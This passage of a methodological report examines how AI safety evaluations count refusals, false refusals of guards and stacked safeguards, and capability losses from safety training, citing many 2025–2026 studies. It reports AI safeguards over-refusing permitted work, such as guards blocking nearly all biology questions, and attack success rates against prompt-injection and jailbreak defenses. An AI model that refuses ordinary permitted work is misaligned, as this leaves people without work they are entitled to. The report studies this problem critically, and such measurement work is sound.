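The published answers don't show how accurate a model would have been if it had answered everything, but they do limit the possible range. Accuracy is lowest if every refused case counts as a failure and highest if every one counts as a success. In the example, the model answers 830 of 1,000 requests correctly and 60 are refused, so its accuracy on all 1,000 must lie between 83.0% and 89.0%. The true value is 86.0%. Leaving out the refused cases gives 88.3%, which would be correct only if the model did as well on the refused requests as on the others.

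*Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) credits the economist Charles Manski with proposing this approach in 1989. The gap between the bounds equals the share of missing cases, here 6 percentage points. Testing more requests doesn't narrow the gap if the guard keeps blocking the same share.

These bounds describe the model's ability. A measure of how well the service works for its users counts a blocked harmless request as a failure, which gives exactly 83.0%.

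Bounds can also show that a ranking is unsupported. In Robertson and colleagues' test, GPT-5 mini's hallucination rate on all questions could be from about 4% to 54%, depending on how it would have answered the half it declined. The range for GPT-5 is about 7% to 17%. Because these ranges overlap, either model could have hallucinated less if both had answered every question.

How refusals are counted hardly matters if few cases are missing. In *HealMed* (2026), four models refused between 0% and 0.44% of medical questions across nine languages. The bounds on their overall accuracy would therefore be less than half a point apart, although they would be 2 points apart for GPT-4o in Zulu, where it refused most often. *VAmoS Bench* (2026), a test of voice agents, counts 57 of its 3,300 phone calls as failures because they have no verdict. Excluding them could change the completion rate only slightly.

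When a model refuses many questions, testers can ask those questions again and tell it to guess. *JMed48k* (2026) did this with questions from Japanese medical licensing exams. To measure how much models relied on images, it compared their accuracy on 2,579 questions with and without the images. GPT-5 mini declined to answer 20.3% of the questions when the images were missing. Its accuracy was 23.1 percentage points higher with images if those refusals count as wrong, but only 2.8 points higher if they all count as correct. When asked again and allowed to guess, it got 24.5% of its guesses right, close to the 20% expected by chance. Using that accuracy for the refused questions gives a difference of 18.1 points.

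Leaving the refused questions out gives a difference of 12.2 points, which is too low because GPT-5 mini tended to refuse when it needed the image. Counting refusals as failures also biases the comparison, because the method that gives the lowest possible accuracy for one system here gives the largest possible difference between two conditions.

### A bias audit that discarded refusals

Researchers who test models for social bias often discard refusals before scoring the responses, because refusals contain little to score. In *Refusal Is Not Scored*, Kashif, Sadek and colleagues (2026) examined what this filtering removes. They gave three small open-weight models (Gemma 3, Llama 3.1 and Mistral) prompts about Americans and North Koreans with current or past mental health conditions. One set asked how the model would feel about situations such as renting a room to the person. The other asked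 what should be done in settings such as housing assistance or caregiving. Each set produced 360 responses.

The filter removed responses that contained a phrase such as "I can't" or were shorter than 50 characters. After checking its output, the researchers confirmed 154 refusals, all from Llama 3.1. In the set about feelings, Llama 3.1 refused 43 of 60 prompts about North Koreans and 20 of 60 about Americans, a ratio of 2.15. In the set about actions, it refused 58 and 33, a ratio of 1.76. Scoring only the other 566 responses would miss this difference in refusals.

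Kashif and colleagues then scored the refusals as well, using two word lists (Bias-Lexicon and HurtLex), a toxic-comment classifier, and four language models as judges. None of these seven instruments detected the difference in refusals. The table divides each instrument's result for North Koreans by its result for Americans, so a ratio above 1 means the instrument measured more bias in responses about North Koreans.

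| Instrument | Feelings, without → with refusals | Actions, without → with refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Bias-Lexicon | 2.16 → 1.95 | 0.98 → 0.81 |
| HurtLex | 0.79 → 1.18 | 0.92 → 1.50 |
| Llama 3.1 as judge | 2.38 → 2.03 | 6.19 → 4.88 |
| Mistral as judge | 4.96 → 3.78 | no responses flagged |

The toxicity classifier flagged no refusals, and the two Gemma judges flagged most responses of every kind, so none of the three could reveal the pattern.

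Putting the refusals back lowered most of the ratios because the instruments usually rated a polite refusal as unbiased. Including refusals therefore reduced the average bias score more for the group that had more of them. In the set about feelings, 137 of 180 responses about North Koreans and 160 of 180 about Americans were not refusals. If an instrument rated every refusal as unbiased, including them would multiply its ratio by 137/160, or 0.86. That would lower the Llama judge's ratio from 2.38 to 2.04, close to the measured 2.03.

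HurtLex's ratio rose by accident, because the software split "can't" into "can" and "t", and HurtLex lists "can" as a hateful term. Without that entry, the ratios with refusals included were 0.77 and 0.97. The Llama judge flagged 17 refusals, and in 10 of them it gave the refusal itself as the reason. But it judged one response at a time, and even a perfect judge working that way could not show which group Llama 3.1 refused more often.

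The original filter also missed 20 of Llama 3.1's refusals about North Koreans because they contained "can't" with a curly apostrophe and the filter looked only for a straight one. It therefore counted 38 refusals instead of 58, and the ratio in the set about actions fell from 1.76 to 1.15. The researchers fixed this by converting all apostrophes to one form before searching. Readers could not detect this error in an audit that didn't publish its filter.

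Kashif and colleagues recommend reporting both the refusal rate for each group and the bias in the responses that answered. They also suggest a separate category for responses that begin with a disclaimer about being an AI and then answer. In the set about feelings, 28 of 160 answers about Americans began this way, compared with 8 of 137 about North Koreans, so counting disclaimers as refusals would have narrowed the difference between the groups.

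The study shows that a standard filter can hide a large disparity, but not how often this happens. Only one of three small models refused anything, and the researchers wrote the prompts to elicit bias. Llama 3.1 may also have refused because of sanctions on North Korea rather than prejudice about nationality, but the filter would hide the disparity in either case.

### The choice of unit

The denominator also depends on what the evaluator counts as one case. Suppose an AI agent runs 1,000 sessions of 50 tool calls each, and 100 of those sessions contain one safety violation. The violation rate is 10% per session but only 0.2% per call. Both rates are correct, but they may give readers very different impressions. If each call independently had a 0.2% chance of a violation, the chance of at least one in 50 calls would be 1 − 0.998^50, or 9.5%.

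A safety intervention can lower the rate of harmful actions per call by adding calls. For example, if the developer requires the agent to make a harmless checking call before every action, the rate falls even though the checks prevent nothing.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Calls per session | 50 | 100 |
| Violations | 100 | 100 |
| Violations per call | 0.2% | 0.1% |
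| Sessions with a violation | 10% | 10% |

The rate per call has halved, but users experience as many violations as before. The extra calls dilute the rate, much as the refusals diluted the bias scores.

Rates per session have the opposite weakness, because a session with one violation counts the same as a session with twenty. An intervention that stopped the agent after its first violation could prevent much harm without changing the rate. *Workerville* (2026), a study of how organizational conditions affect the safety of AI agents, therefore reports both the share of episodes that were unsafe and the average number of triggering events per unsafe episode.

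*VAmoS Bench* shows how much the choice of unit can matter. A review of failed test criteria found 27 clear cases in which what a voice agent said didn't match what it did. That is 2.1% of the 1,290 failures and at most 0.8% of the 3,300 calls, but the cases involved 10 of the 11 agents tested. The share of calls is most useful for estimating how often a customer would encounter the problem, while the share of agents shows how widespread it is among products.

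### When to leave refusals out

Conditional metrics, which cover only answered requests, aren't inherently misleading. A user who has just received an answer wants to know how likely it is to be correct. In the example that probability is 88.3%, not the overall accuracy of 83.0%. Şenol compares abstention to a physician referring a difficult case to a specialist. The physician's error rate on the remaining cases and the number of referrals are both meaningful. Similarly, a company that has people review its moderator's uncertain decisions needs to know the error rate on the decisions nobody reviews.

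Counting refusals as failures can make a result meaningless. *JudgeSense* (2026) tests whether language models acting as judges give the same verdict when the wording of their instructions changes. A judge that refuses one version hasn't given two conflicting verdicts, so counting the refusal as a disagreement would be inaccurate. Treating refusal as a third kind of verdict would be worse, because a judge that refused everything would then have perfect consistency. The paper excludes refusals but reports how many pairs remain and how often each judge refused. It also compares judges on the items they all answered and gives a worst-case figure that counts every refusal as a disagreement.

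*JMed48k* does the opposite in its main results because a licensing exam tests whether candidates know the answers. It counts refusals, unreadable responses and technical errors as wrong, so a model can't raise its score by skipping difficult questions. Either approach can be appropriate if the report also gives coverage, which lets readers calculate one accuracy from the other.

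## False refusals measured on easy requests or one safeguard at a time

Coverage of 94% in the example means a false-refusal rate of 6%, but that rate applies only to a service where one request in ten is long. The guard blocks none of the short requests and 60% of the long ones. If a share s of the test requests are long, a tester will measure

false-refusal rate = s × 60%

The same guard will have a false refusal rate of 0% on a few hundred one-line questions, 60% on long requests alone, and 30% on an even mix of the two. Each rate is accurate for its test set, but the 60% is ten times the everyday rate, and a test with only one-line questions misses the false refusals entirely.

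Public test sets show a similar spread. Al Hasan and Biswas found that Llama-3-8B refused 11.12% of the harmless prompts in OR-Bench, which resemble unsafe instructions. It refused 4.22% in XSTest and 2.80% in BOLD, whose prompts come from Wikipedia and are mostly harmless. A developer could therefore report a refusal rate about four times higher for this model by choosing a different test. The comparison between models depended less on the test, since Qwen-2.5-7B refused far less than Llama-3-8B on both OR-Bench (0.80%) and XSTest (0.44%).

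### What each kind of test set can support

Only a random sample of ordinary traffic can directly estimate how often users get blocked, but it contains few unusual requests. If one conversation in 500 concerns chemistry, a sample of 5,000 has about ten of them, and a guard that blocks half of those adds only 0.1 percentage points to the overall block rate. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* therefore also gives results for chemistry questions, where the guard increased refusals more noticeably.

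Traffic is also unlabeled, and some of the refused requests may be harmful. Unless someone reviews them, the share of traffic that a guard refuses is only an upper limit on its false refusals. A small sample can also miss rare refusals. If a tester sees none in n requests, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n (at 95% confidence), which is 1% for 300 requests.

Harmless requests that look dangerous, such as "How do I blow up a balloon?", are better for comparing versions of a system because they produce enough refusals to reveal a difference. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, used two sets of such requests to study false refusals. They trained Llama-3.1-8B on 1,024 ordinary instructions and 256 refusals of harmful requests, and varied only the wording of the refusals. When each refusal began with a stock apology and then gave a reason, the model answered 39% of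 the harmless XSTest prompts. When each refusal gave only a reason that named the requested action, the model answered 80%. It complied with at most 5% of harmful prompts in either case.

The drop in false refusals from 61% to 20% is large, but we can't calculate its effect on users without an estimate of how common such prompts are. It would lower the false refusal rate across all traffic by 0.41 percentage points if these prompts make up 1% of traffic, but by only about 0.004 points if they make up 0.01%.

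Long or specialized tasks show how false refusals affect people whose work differs from the average. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Claude Fable 5 refused nearly 100% of Vals AI's biology and cybersecurity questions, while the fallback rate on Artificial Analysis's broader set of tasks was 8%. The higher figure was a better guide for biologists than for most other customers. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* acknowledges that a new guard flagged harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, which a test made of chat questions could miss. Anthropic also found that Claude Sonnet 5 had a higher false-refusal rate than Sonnet 4.6 on cybersecurity-related coding cases. Long sessions increase the risk of a false refusal because a guard may check every step.

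### Thresholds that do not carry over

Many guards score each request and block it if the score exceeds a threshold. Developers often choose the threshold so that the guard blocks a fixed share of some harmless collection, such as 1%. Quoting that 1% as the false-refusal rate assumes that it holds for other harmless requests. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, Abrar Alotaibi and Moataz Ahmed tested this assumption by setting thresholds on 805 general instructions, then applying them to 100 harmless requests written as counterparts to harmful ones and to 400 requests from OR-Bench.

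The table shows results for two probes, small classifiers that take a model's internal activations as input. One uses activations from a middle layer of Vicuna-7B, an older open-weight chat model, and the other uses activations from an early layer.

| Harmless requests | Blocked by the middle-layer probe | Blocked by the early-layer probe |
|---|---|---|
| General instructions used to set the threshold | 1.8% | 1.3% |
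| Counterparts to harmful requests | 26% | 7% |
| OR-Bench | 15% | 1% |

A probe's score can depend on subject and style as well as harm. Alotaibi and Ahmed measured how reliably each probe separated two sets of prompts, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The early-layer probe reached 0.64 when separating harmful requests from harmless ones, but 0.87 when separating two harmless collections. A threshold that suits one harmless collection can therefore be far too strict for another.

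A guard can also refuse less often in production than on the data used to set its threshold. Cunningham and colleagues set two of Anthropic's guards to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. On production traffic, one refused 0.073% and the other 0.038%. Their refusal rates on WildChat would not have shown this difference, because the researchers had made them equal.

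### Safeguards measured one at a time

Many services use several safeguards at once, and their combined false-refusal rate can't be calculated from the individual rates alone. Suppose the operator in the example adds a second guard that blocks 50 of the 100 long requests and no short ones. If the two guards acted independently across all traffic, their combined rate would be 1 − 0.94 × 0.95, or 10.7%. That is 107 requests, more than the number of long requests. The true number is between 60 and 100, depending on how many requests both guards block. An operator who knows which requests each guard blocks can count those blocked by at least one.

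The union is exact for guards that only accept or reject the same input. It can be wrong when a safeguard changes what the model or a later safeguard receives. Alotaibi and Ahmed tested a stack of seven safeguards on Vicuna-7B. Two of the seven make such changes. One is a prompt that encourages the model to refuse. The other, a perturbation aggregator, alters some characters in several copies of the request, checks whether most copies lead to an answer or a refusal, and returns a response of the more common kind. The remaining five are the two probes, a guard model and two filters that look for unusual text. The table gives the false-refusal rates.

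| Safeguard | Counterparts to harmful requests | OR-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8% | 16% |
| Either text filter | 8% | 16% |
| Early-layer probe | 15% | 17% |
| Perturbation aggregator | 20% | 31% |
| Middle-layer probe | 26% | 25% |
| Guard model | 26% | 35% |
| Refusal prompt | 39% | 86% |
| All seven, union of separate results | 60% | 90% |
| All seven, measured together | 83% | 99.5% |

On the 100 counterpart requests, the assembled stack refused all 60 that at least one safeguard had refused on its own, plus 23 that none had. Alotaibi and Ahmed attribute the extra refusals to interactions involving the refusal prompt and the aggregator. As a simplified illustration, suppose the model refuses whenever a request's apparent risk exceeds 10. The refusal prompt alone might raise a request's risk from 6 to 9, and altered characters alone might do the same, so the model answers in both tests.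 Together they raise the risk to 12, and the model refuses.

How many false refusals a safeguard adds depends on which other safeguards are present. The guard model raises the false refusal rate from 8% to 26% when used alone, but removing it from the full stack lowers the rate only from 83% to 82%.

The union is also below the 81% that Alotaibi and Ahmed calculate for independent refusals, and they infer that the safeguards tend to refuse the same requests. Part of this overlap comes from Vicuna-7B itself, which refuses 8% of requests without any safeguard. Each safeguard's rate includes those refusals, so the calculation treats them as seven independent events. Counting them once, and treating only the additional refusals as independent, gives an expected union of about 68%, assuming that no safeguard makes the model answer a request it would otherwise refuse.

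Subtracting the model's own refusals also changes the comparison between test sets. The guard model adds nearly the same amount on both, 18 points on one set and 19 on the other, although its total rates are 26% and 35%. The refusal prompt adds 31 points and 70. The ranking of the safeguards can also depend on the set. The aggregator has a lower rate than the middle-layer probe on the counterparts and a higher one on OR-Bench, though their confidence intervals overlap on both.

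Testing safeguards separately also understated how often attacks still succeeded. Alotaibi and Ahmed left the guard model out of this comparison because it stopped nearly every attack in their main test. When they tested the other six safeguards separately, all six failed on the same 47% of attack goals. When they tested the six together, attacks succeeded on 57%. The best of the six allowed 65% on its own, so an operator relying on the separate results would have expected an improvement of 17 points and got 7. With Llama-2, a more cautious model, the separate results predicted 1%, but the combined safeguards allowed 6%.

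These gaps may be larger or smaller in current products. Both models are old and small, and reordering the safeguards would make a different system. Llama-2 also refused half of the counterpart requests without any safeguards. On that model, the union and the assembled stack both reached 100% false refusals, which left no room for a difference.

### One average over many configurations

An average across models or settings can be low even when one combination is nearly unusable. In *SKILLSHIELD*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested a defense for coding agents that adds written security instructions, called skills, to the standing prompt. They gave six models 731 harmless software tasks and report an average false-refusal rate of 0.14%, or one task in 731.

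That average is for skills based on known attacks. The researchers also based skills on records of an agent failing to refuse harmful requests. Some of these skills each covered one of four "bundles" of related threats, and their average false-refusal rate was 1.49%. With the skill for one bundle, Qwen3-Coder-Next refused 16.3% of the tasks (about 119), compared with 0.27% (two tasks) when the skill for that bundle was based on known attacks.

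If the 1.49% average weights all 24 combinations of model and bundle equally, this one combination contributes 0.68 percentage points of it, and the other 23 average about 0.85%. An operator who plans to use that model and bundle needs the 16.3% figure, because the other models' results don't affect its users.

Wu and colleagues explain that skills based on known attacks usually name specific command patterns, while those based on failures describe broader warning signs that harmless tasks can share. The broader bundle skills offered little extra protection in return. Harmful execution requests succeeded at an average rate of 35.4% with them, compared with 36.2% with bundle skills based on known attacks.

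Each model also received only a task description and gave a single reply, so the test could not detect a refusal halfway through a session. Wu and colleagues counted only refusals on safety grounds and did not measure whether the agents completed the tasks. Ordinary software tasks may also be easy cases for this defense. An administrator's request to delete logs or change passwords is more likely to involve commands that resemble an attack.

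### Refusal rates on production traffic

Anthropic has published several figures from its own traffic, but they measure different things.

| Guard | What the figure covers | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Prototype, 2025 | Claude.ai traffic refused | About 44% |
| Improved guard, same subject area, 2025 | False positives on Claude.ai traffic | About 1.74% |
| Improved guard, chemical weapons only, 2025 | Increase in refusals over the unguarded model, 5,000 conversations | 0.38 points |
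| Guard for Claude Sonnet 4.5, December 2025 | Queries flagged during one month | 0.05% |
| Updated biology guard for Fable 5, August 2026 | Change in biology fallbacks since launch | About 85% fewer |

The three figures from 2025 belong to three different guards. *Constitutional Classifiers* reports that people spent thousands of hours trying to get past the prototype, which refused 44% of traffic. The 0.38-point increase in refusals comes from a later guard that covers a narrower subject. Combining the prototype's results under attack with the later guard's refusal rate would describe a system that nobody tested.

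The 0.05% figure comes from a shadow deployment, in which a guard processes live traffic without acting on it. Cunningham and colleagues compare it with the earlier figure of 0.38 percentage points, but the new figure is a share of queries and the earlier one is based on conversations. If a conversation had five queries, each with an independent 0.05% chance of a flag, about 0.25% of conversations would contain one, so the change of unit could explain much of the apparent improvement. Another difference makes the new guard look worse, because its rate includes queries that the model would have refused anyway, while the earlier figure covers only additional refusals.

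The main text also doesn't give the number of queries for the month. Estimating a rate of 0.05% to within a tenth of its value requires roughly 770,000 queries, and a sample of 5,000 would contain only two or three flags.

The figures for Fable 5 are relative. The original guard caught almost all biology questions, so an 85% reduction would leave roughly 15% of them triggering a fallback if the mix of questions stayed the same. Some of these fallbacks would be intended, because Anthropic still plans to block work such as virology and molecular design that could also help an attacker, so researchers in those fields may see little improvement. A fallback also disrupts the user's work less than a refusal, since the user still gets an answer.

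Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) adds that some users could see roughly 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session. It gives no starting rate, so the drop could be from 1 intervention per session to 0.4, or from 0.01 to 0.004. According to Anthropic, Fable 5.1's guards produce fewer false positives than Fable 5's did at launch but are still more likely to trigger than those of Claude Opus 5, so a customer switching from Opus 5 should expect more interruptions.

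## Capability losses that the chosen benchmarks do not show

Unlike a guard, refusal training can make the answers themselves worse. Suppose the operator in the example replaces the guard with refusal training. The model still answers every harmless request, but its accuracy on long requests falls from 50% to 40%, so one in five of the long answers that used to be right is now wrong. Overall accuracy on the 1,000 requests falls only from 86% to 85%. If a share s of the test questions are long, a benchmark will show

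measured loss = s × 10 percentage points

A benchmark made up of short questions would show no loss at all.

### The safety tax on reasoning models

*Safety Tax* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports the best-known measurements of this kind of loss. It studied reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer. The main model was s1.1-32B, an open-weight model that other researchers had built by training Qwen-32B-instruct further on reasoning. Huang and colleagues fine-tuned it on 1,000 safety examples in five passes, and compared two sets of examples. In DirectRefusal, every example has the same one-line thought ("I should not answer this question!") followed by a refusal. In SafeChain, each example contains long reasoning before the response.

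The last column below gives the share of 1,000 harmful test questions that got a harmful answer, according to a moderation model.

| Model | AIME24 (competition math) | GPQA (graduate science) | MATH500 | Average | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 16.7% | 40.4% | 65.2% | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| s1.1-32B | 40.0% | 58.6% | 91.6% | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| With DirectRefusal | 13.3% | 35.4% | 48.8% | 32.5% | 0.8% |
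| With SafeChain | 30.0% | 51.5% | 87.4% | 56.3% | 30.8% |

DirectRefusal almost eliminated harmful answers, but it lowered average accuracy by 31 points, below the model's score before it was trained to reason. SafeChain halved the harmful answers and lowered average accuracy by 7 points.

The SafeChain losses also show how an easy benchmark understates damage. The model lost 10 points on AIME24, 7.1 on GPQA and only 4.2 on MATH500, where its score had been almost perfect. A model can answer most questions on a benchmark that is easy for it with ability to spare, so it can get worse and still get them right. The change is easier to see in the number of errors on MATH500, which rose by half, from 42 to 63.

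The pattern across the three tests is weaker evidence than it looks, because AIME24 has only 30 problems and a 10-point loss there is only three problems. The average gives AIME24 as much weight as MATH500, which has 500 problems. When all 728 questions are pooled, accuracy falls from 80.5% to 75.3%, which is still too large a drop to attribute to chance.

The loss of accuracy also varied between models. On GPQA, SafeChain lowered the accuracy of a DeepSeek reasoning model by only 1 point, or two questions. Huang and colleagues suggest that the model lost little because a related DeepSeek model had written the SafeChain examples. Its safety also improved less, with harmful answers falling from 50.7% to 42.1%. LIMO-32B lost 8.1 points on GPQA, and its harmful answers rose slightly, from 29.5% to 30.5%.

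Safety training may not account for the whole loss. Any narrow fine-tuning might have done some of the damage, and the comparison doesn't include a model fine-tuned on 1,000 harmless examples to test this. The accuracy figures also don't separate wrong answers from refusals. A model trained on a thousand one-line thoughts may skip its reasoning or decline math problems, which would lower its score even if it could still solve them. Huang and colleagues add that their results may not carry over to safety training by reinforcement learning, which they didn't test.

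### Damage outside the tested subjects

A defense can greatly reduce accuracy in one subject and not reduce it in another. In *When LLM Defenses Backfire*, Zhang and colleagues tested their defenses on GSM8K (grade-school math word problems), IFEval (instructions that a program can check, such as a required format) and three subjects from MMLU-Pro (difficult multiple-choice questions). The table gives the change in accuracy for Llama-3.1-8B, in percentage points.

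| Defense | GSM8K | IFEval | Health | Law | MMLU-Pro math |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LlamaGuard, which checks the output | 0.0 | −0.6 | −38.0 | −22.1 | −0.4 |
| Self-Defend, which has the model reflect before answering | 0.0 | −8.3 | −39.6 | −0.9 | −1.9 |
| Self-Reminder, a safety prompt | −32.9 | +0.7 | −38.3 | −22.3 | −27.6 |
| PPL, which rejects improbable wording | 0.0 | −1.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

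A developer who tested LlamaGuard only on math and instruction following would report almost no loss, although accuracy on health questions fell from 53% to 15%. LlamaGuard doesn't rewrite answers, so the drop presumably comes from blocked answers being counted as wrong. If it blocked right and wrong answers at the same rate, it must have blocked about 72% of the health questions. A false-refusal test on ordinary chat would also have missed this, because the share of harmless Open Assistant requests that the model fully refused rose only from 1.6% to 2.8% with LlamaGuard.

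Zhang and colleagues rate PPL, a filter that looks for improbable wording, the best defense for preserving performance, despite its high refusal rate on Open Assistant. The filter probably almost never triggers on benchmark questions, because they are carefully written. The benchmark scores are accurate, but they only measure performance on text that the filter rarely blocks.

Self-Reminder can appear to improve or reduce capability, depending on the benchmark. It slightly improved instruction following but lowered accuracy on GSM8K by about 33 percentage points.

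### Multiple choice and free writing

Evaluators often score multiple-choice questions without letting the model write anything. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, describe the usual method for MMLU, a broad set of four-option exam questions. The evaluator gives the model the question and options, and counts as its answer whichever of the letters A to D the model assigns the highest probability as the next piece of text. A model that would have started its reply with an apology can still get full marks, because it never writes a reply.

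Guessing also shrinks the measured loss. If a model knows the answers to a share k of the questions and guesses at random among c options on the rest,

accuracy = k + (1 − k) / c

On a multiple-choice benchmark with four options per question, a model that forgets the answers to 10% of the questions loses only 7.5 percentage points of accuracy, because it guesses a quarter of those answers correctly.

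In *Efficient Safety Retrofitting Against Jailbreaking for LLMs*, Garcia-Gasulla, Tormos and colleagues (2025) tested models on both closed and open-ended questions. They built a dataset, Egida, from 2,949 harmful requests and 18 styles of attack. They used it to train four Llama and Qwen models with direct preference optimization (DPO), a method that shows the model a preferred and a rejected response to the same request. The attack success rate fell by 10 to 30 percentage points. All four models scored about the same as before on the Open LLM Leaderboard, six benchmarks that mostly have fixed answers.

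After safety training, Llama-3.1-70B scored dramatically lower on an open-ended version of MMLU, in which the model writes out its answer. Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues scored these answers with ROUGE, which counts the words and phrases that a response shares with a reference answer. They caution that safety training changes the style of responses, which can lower the score by itself. For example, if the reference answer has four words, a response with exactly those words scores 1.0 in a common version of ROUGE. An equally correct 16-word response that contains the same four words scores 0.4, because only a quarter of its words match.

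Refusals are another possible cause. After training on nearly 4,000 examples, Llama-3.1-70B started refusing more than 20% of the harmless requests in OR-Bench, while the refusal rates of the other three models stayed fairly stable. Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues think this may explain the fall, and they believe the model kept its factual knowledge. Users would get worse service either way, but fixing refusals would require different training data, while a change of style may need no remedy. People could tell the two apart by reading a sample of the responses.

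In further tests with 10,000 to 100,000 examples, Llama-3.1-8B lost much of its open-ended score while its leaderboard score stayed relatively stable. With 50,000 examples it refused up to 35% of the main OR-Bench set and 70% of the hard one. Qwen-2.5-72B didn't refuse more often even with 100,000 examples, but it lost around 10% of its leaderboard score, so neither kind of test alone would have shown both models' problems.

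### Averages over several tests

Averaging over K tests divides a loss on any one of them by K, and gains elsewhere can cancel the remainder. An example comes from Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Realignment of Language Models*, who developed a way to adjust the strength of a model's alignment training after the training is over. The system calculates a score for each possible next word twice, with and without a small trained add-on, and combines the two:

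combined score = λ × (score with the add-on) + (1 − λ) × (score without it)

At λ = 0, the system is a chat model with no preference training. At λ = 1, it is that model after DPO training on examples of helpful, honest and harmless responses. At λ = 2, the formula extrapolates by the same distance again in the same direction. The table gives the results for Qwen2.5-7B, with averages calculated from the published scores.

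| Test | λ = 0 | λ = 1 | λ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 71.4 | 70.4 | 69.3 |
| CMMLU (exam questions in Chinese) | 81.8 | 81.3 | 80.5 |
| GSM8K | 82.2 | 72.7 | 65.5 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 56.4 | 58.4 | 61.1 |
| Average | 73.0 | 70.7 | 69.1 |

Zhu and colleagues write that reasoning ability "decreases slightly" as alignment gets stronger. That fairly describes MMLU and the average, which falls by 3.9 points between λ = 0 and λ = 2, but accuracy on GSM8K falls by 16.7 points. GSM8K is the only one of the four tests that requires several steps of written reasoning. Even at λ = 1, which involves no extrapolation, the model loses 9.5 points on GSM8K and only 2.3 on average.

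The higher TruthfulQA score also raises the average. Zhu and colleagues attribute the gain to the honesty examples in the training data, so it is part of what the training was meant to achieve. Including it in a measure of capability loss makes the loss look smaller. The average of the other three tests falls by 6.7 points.

Llama-3.1-8B had a much smaller loss. Its GSM8K accuracy rose from 57.0% to 60.7% at λ = 1, then fell to 54.7% at λ = 2. Its four-test average was 1.3 points higher at λ = 2 than at λ = 0, so a reader who saw only the averages would conclude that the strongest setting improved the model. Averages can also hide a loss in one language, although the Chinese test score barely changed here.

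A similar problem appeared in conversation. In MT-Bench, a model answers a question and then a follow-up, and a judge scores each reply out of 10. Between λ = 0 and λ = 2, Qwen2.5-7B's score rose from 7.43 to 8.51 on the first question and fell from 7.01 to 5.58 on the follow-up, so the average of the two fell by less than 0.2. In one case, a model solved a puzzle about colored cars in a parking lot. When then asked to list the car colors from last to first, it ranked colors by their general popularity instead of using the puzzle.

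Zhu and colleagues attribute this to training data that contained only single exchanges. That can't be the whole explanation, because ordinary DPO training of the full model on the same data raised the follow-up score to 7.80. A test with only one question per conversation would have shown an improvement in both cases.

### Win rates against a weak reference

Some developers measure a model's usefulness by its win rate, the share of prompts on which a judge prefers its response to a reference model's. StruQ and SecAlign are defenses that train a model to resist prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the model processes, such as a web page. Their developers measured win rates against davinci003, an older OpenAI model, with and without each defense. The win rates were very similar, and the developers concluded that the defenses preserved usefulness.

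A weak reference makes different models look alike because they all beat it. A standard way to model such comparisons gives each system a strength and assumes that a system of strength s beats a reference of strength r in s / (s + r) of comparisons. Suppose the undefended model has strength 19 and the reference has strength 1, so the model wins 95% of the time. A defended model with strength 10.9 would win only 36% of direct comparisons with the undefended one, but it would still beat the reference 92% of the time, just 3 points less than the undefended model.

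In *A Critical Evaluation of Defenses against Prompt Injection Attacks*, Jia, Shao and colleagues (2025) compared the defended models directly with the undefended Llama-3-8B-Instruct. SecAlign won 36.4% of the comparisons and StruQ 21.6%. They also recommend measuring absolute utility, which scores responses against known correct answers and needs no reference model. They measured it on a scale from 0 to 1, using 700 prompts from seven language tasks, such as summarizing text and detecting spam, and 200 questions from MMLU.

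| Starting model | Version | Language tasks | MMLU questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Undefended | 0.65 | 0.45 |
| | StruQ | 0.54 | 0.35 |
| | SecAlign | 0.48 | 0.34 |
| Llama-3-8B base model | Fine-tuned without a defense | 0.58 | 0.42 |
| | StruQ | 0.54 | 0.39 |
| | SecAlign | 0.54 | 0.37 |

The losses on Llama-3-8B-Instruct are large. Guessing scores 0.25 on four-option questions, so a fall from 0.45 to 0.35 halves the model's margin over chance.

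The original developers' conclusion is better supported for the models built from the base version, which Meta had not yet trained to follow instructions. Their scores fell by 0.03 to 0.05, and they won 48% (StruQ) and 55% (SecAlign) of direct comparisons with the undefended version. All four scores fell, but none of the drops is distinguishable from noise if the scores are treated as independent samples.

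The two halves of the table have different baselines. The undefended version of the base model was fine-tuned on clean data, so the comparison isolates the effect of the defense. The undefended Llama-3-8B-Instruct had no such extra fine-tuning, so the larger losses measured against it may come partly from fine-tuning that overwrote Meta's own instruction training, which would have happened even without the defense. An operator who applies StruQ to the Instruct model gets the whole loss whatever its cause, but the base model's smaller losses are better evidence of whether resistance to prompt injection must reduce usefulness.

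### Samples too small to show a loss

Even a well-chosen benchmark can miss a loss if it has too few questions. The number needed in each condition to detect a fall in accuracy from p₁ to p₂ is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the test 80% power, so it detects a real fall of this size four times out of five. For a fall from 80% to 78%, the formula gives 7.85 × 0.3316 / 0.0004, or about 6,500 questions with the safety intervention and another 6,500 without it. Few evaluations are that large. The table shows the smallest fall from 80% that evaluations of various sizes can detect with the same power.

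| Questions per condition | Example | Smallest detectable fall |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | AIME24 | 33 points |
| 200 | A typical subsample | 12 points |
| 500 | MATH500 | 7.5 points |
| 1,300 | All of GSM8K | 4.6 points |
| 14,042 | All of MMLU | 1.4 points |

A paired comparison needs fewer questions. If both systems answer the same questions, only those that exactly one system gets right provide information about the difference. If the intervention turns 4% of answers from right to wrong and 2% from wrong to right, the net loss is again 2 points, but about 1,200 questions are enough to detect it.

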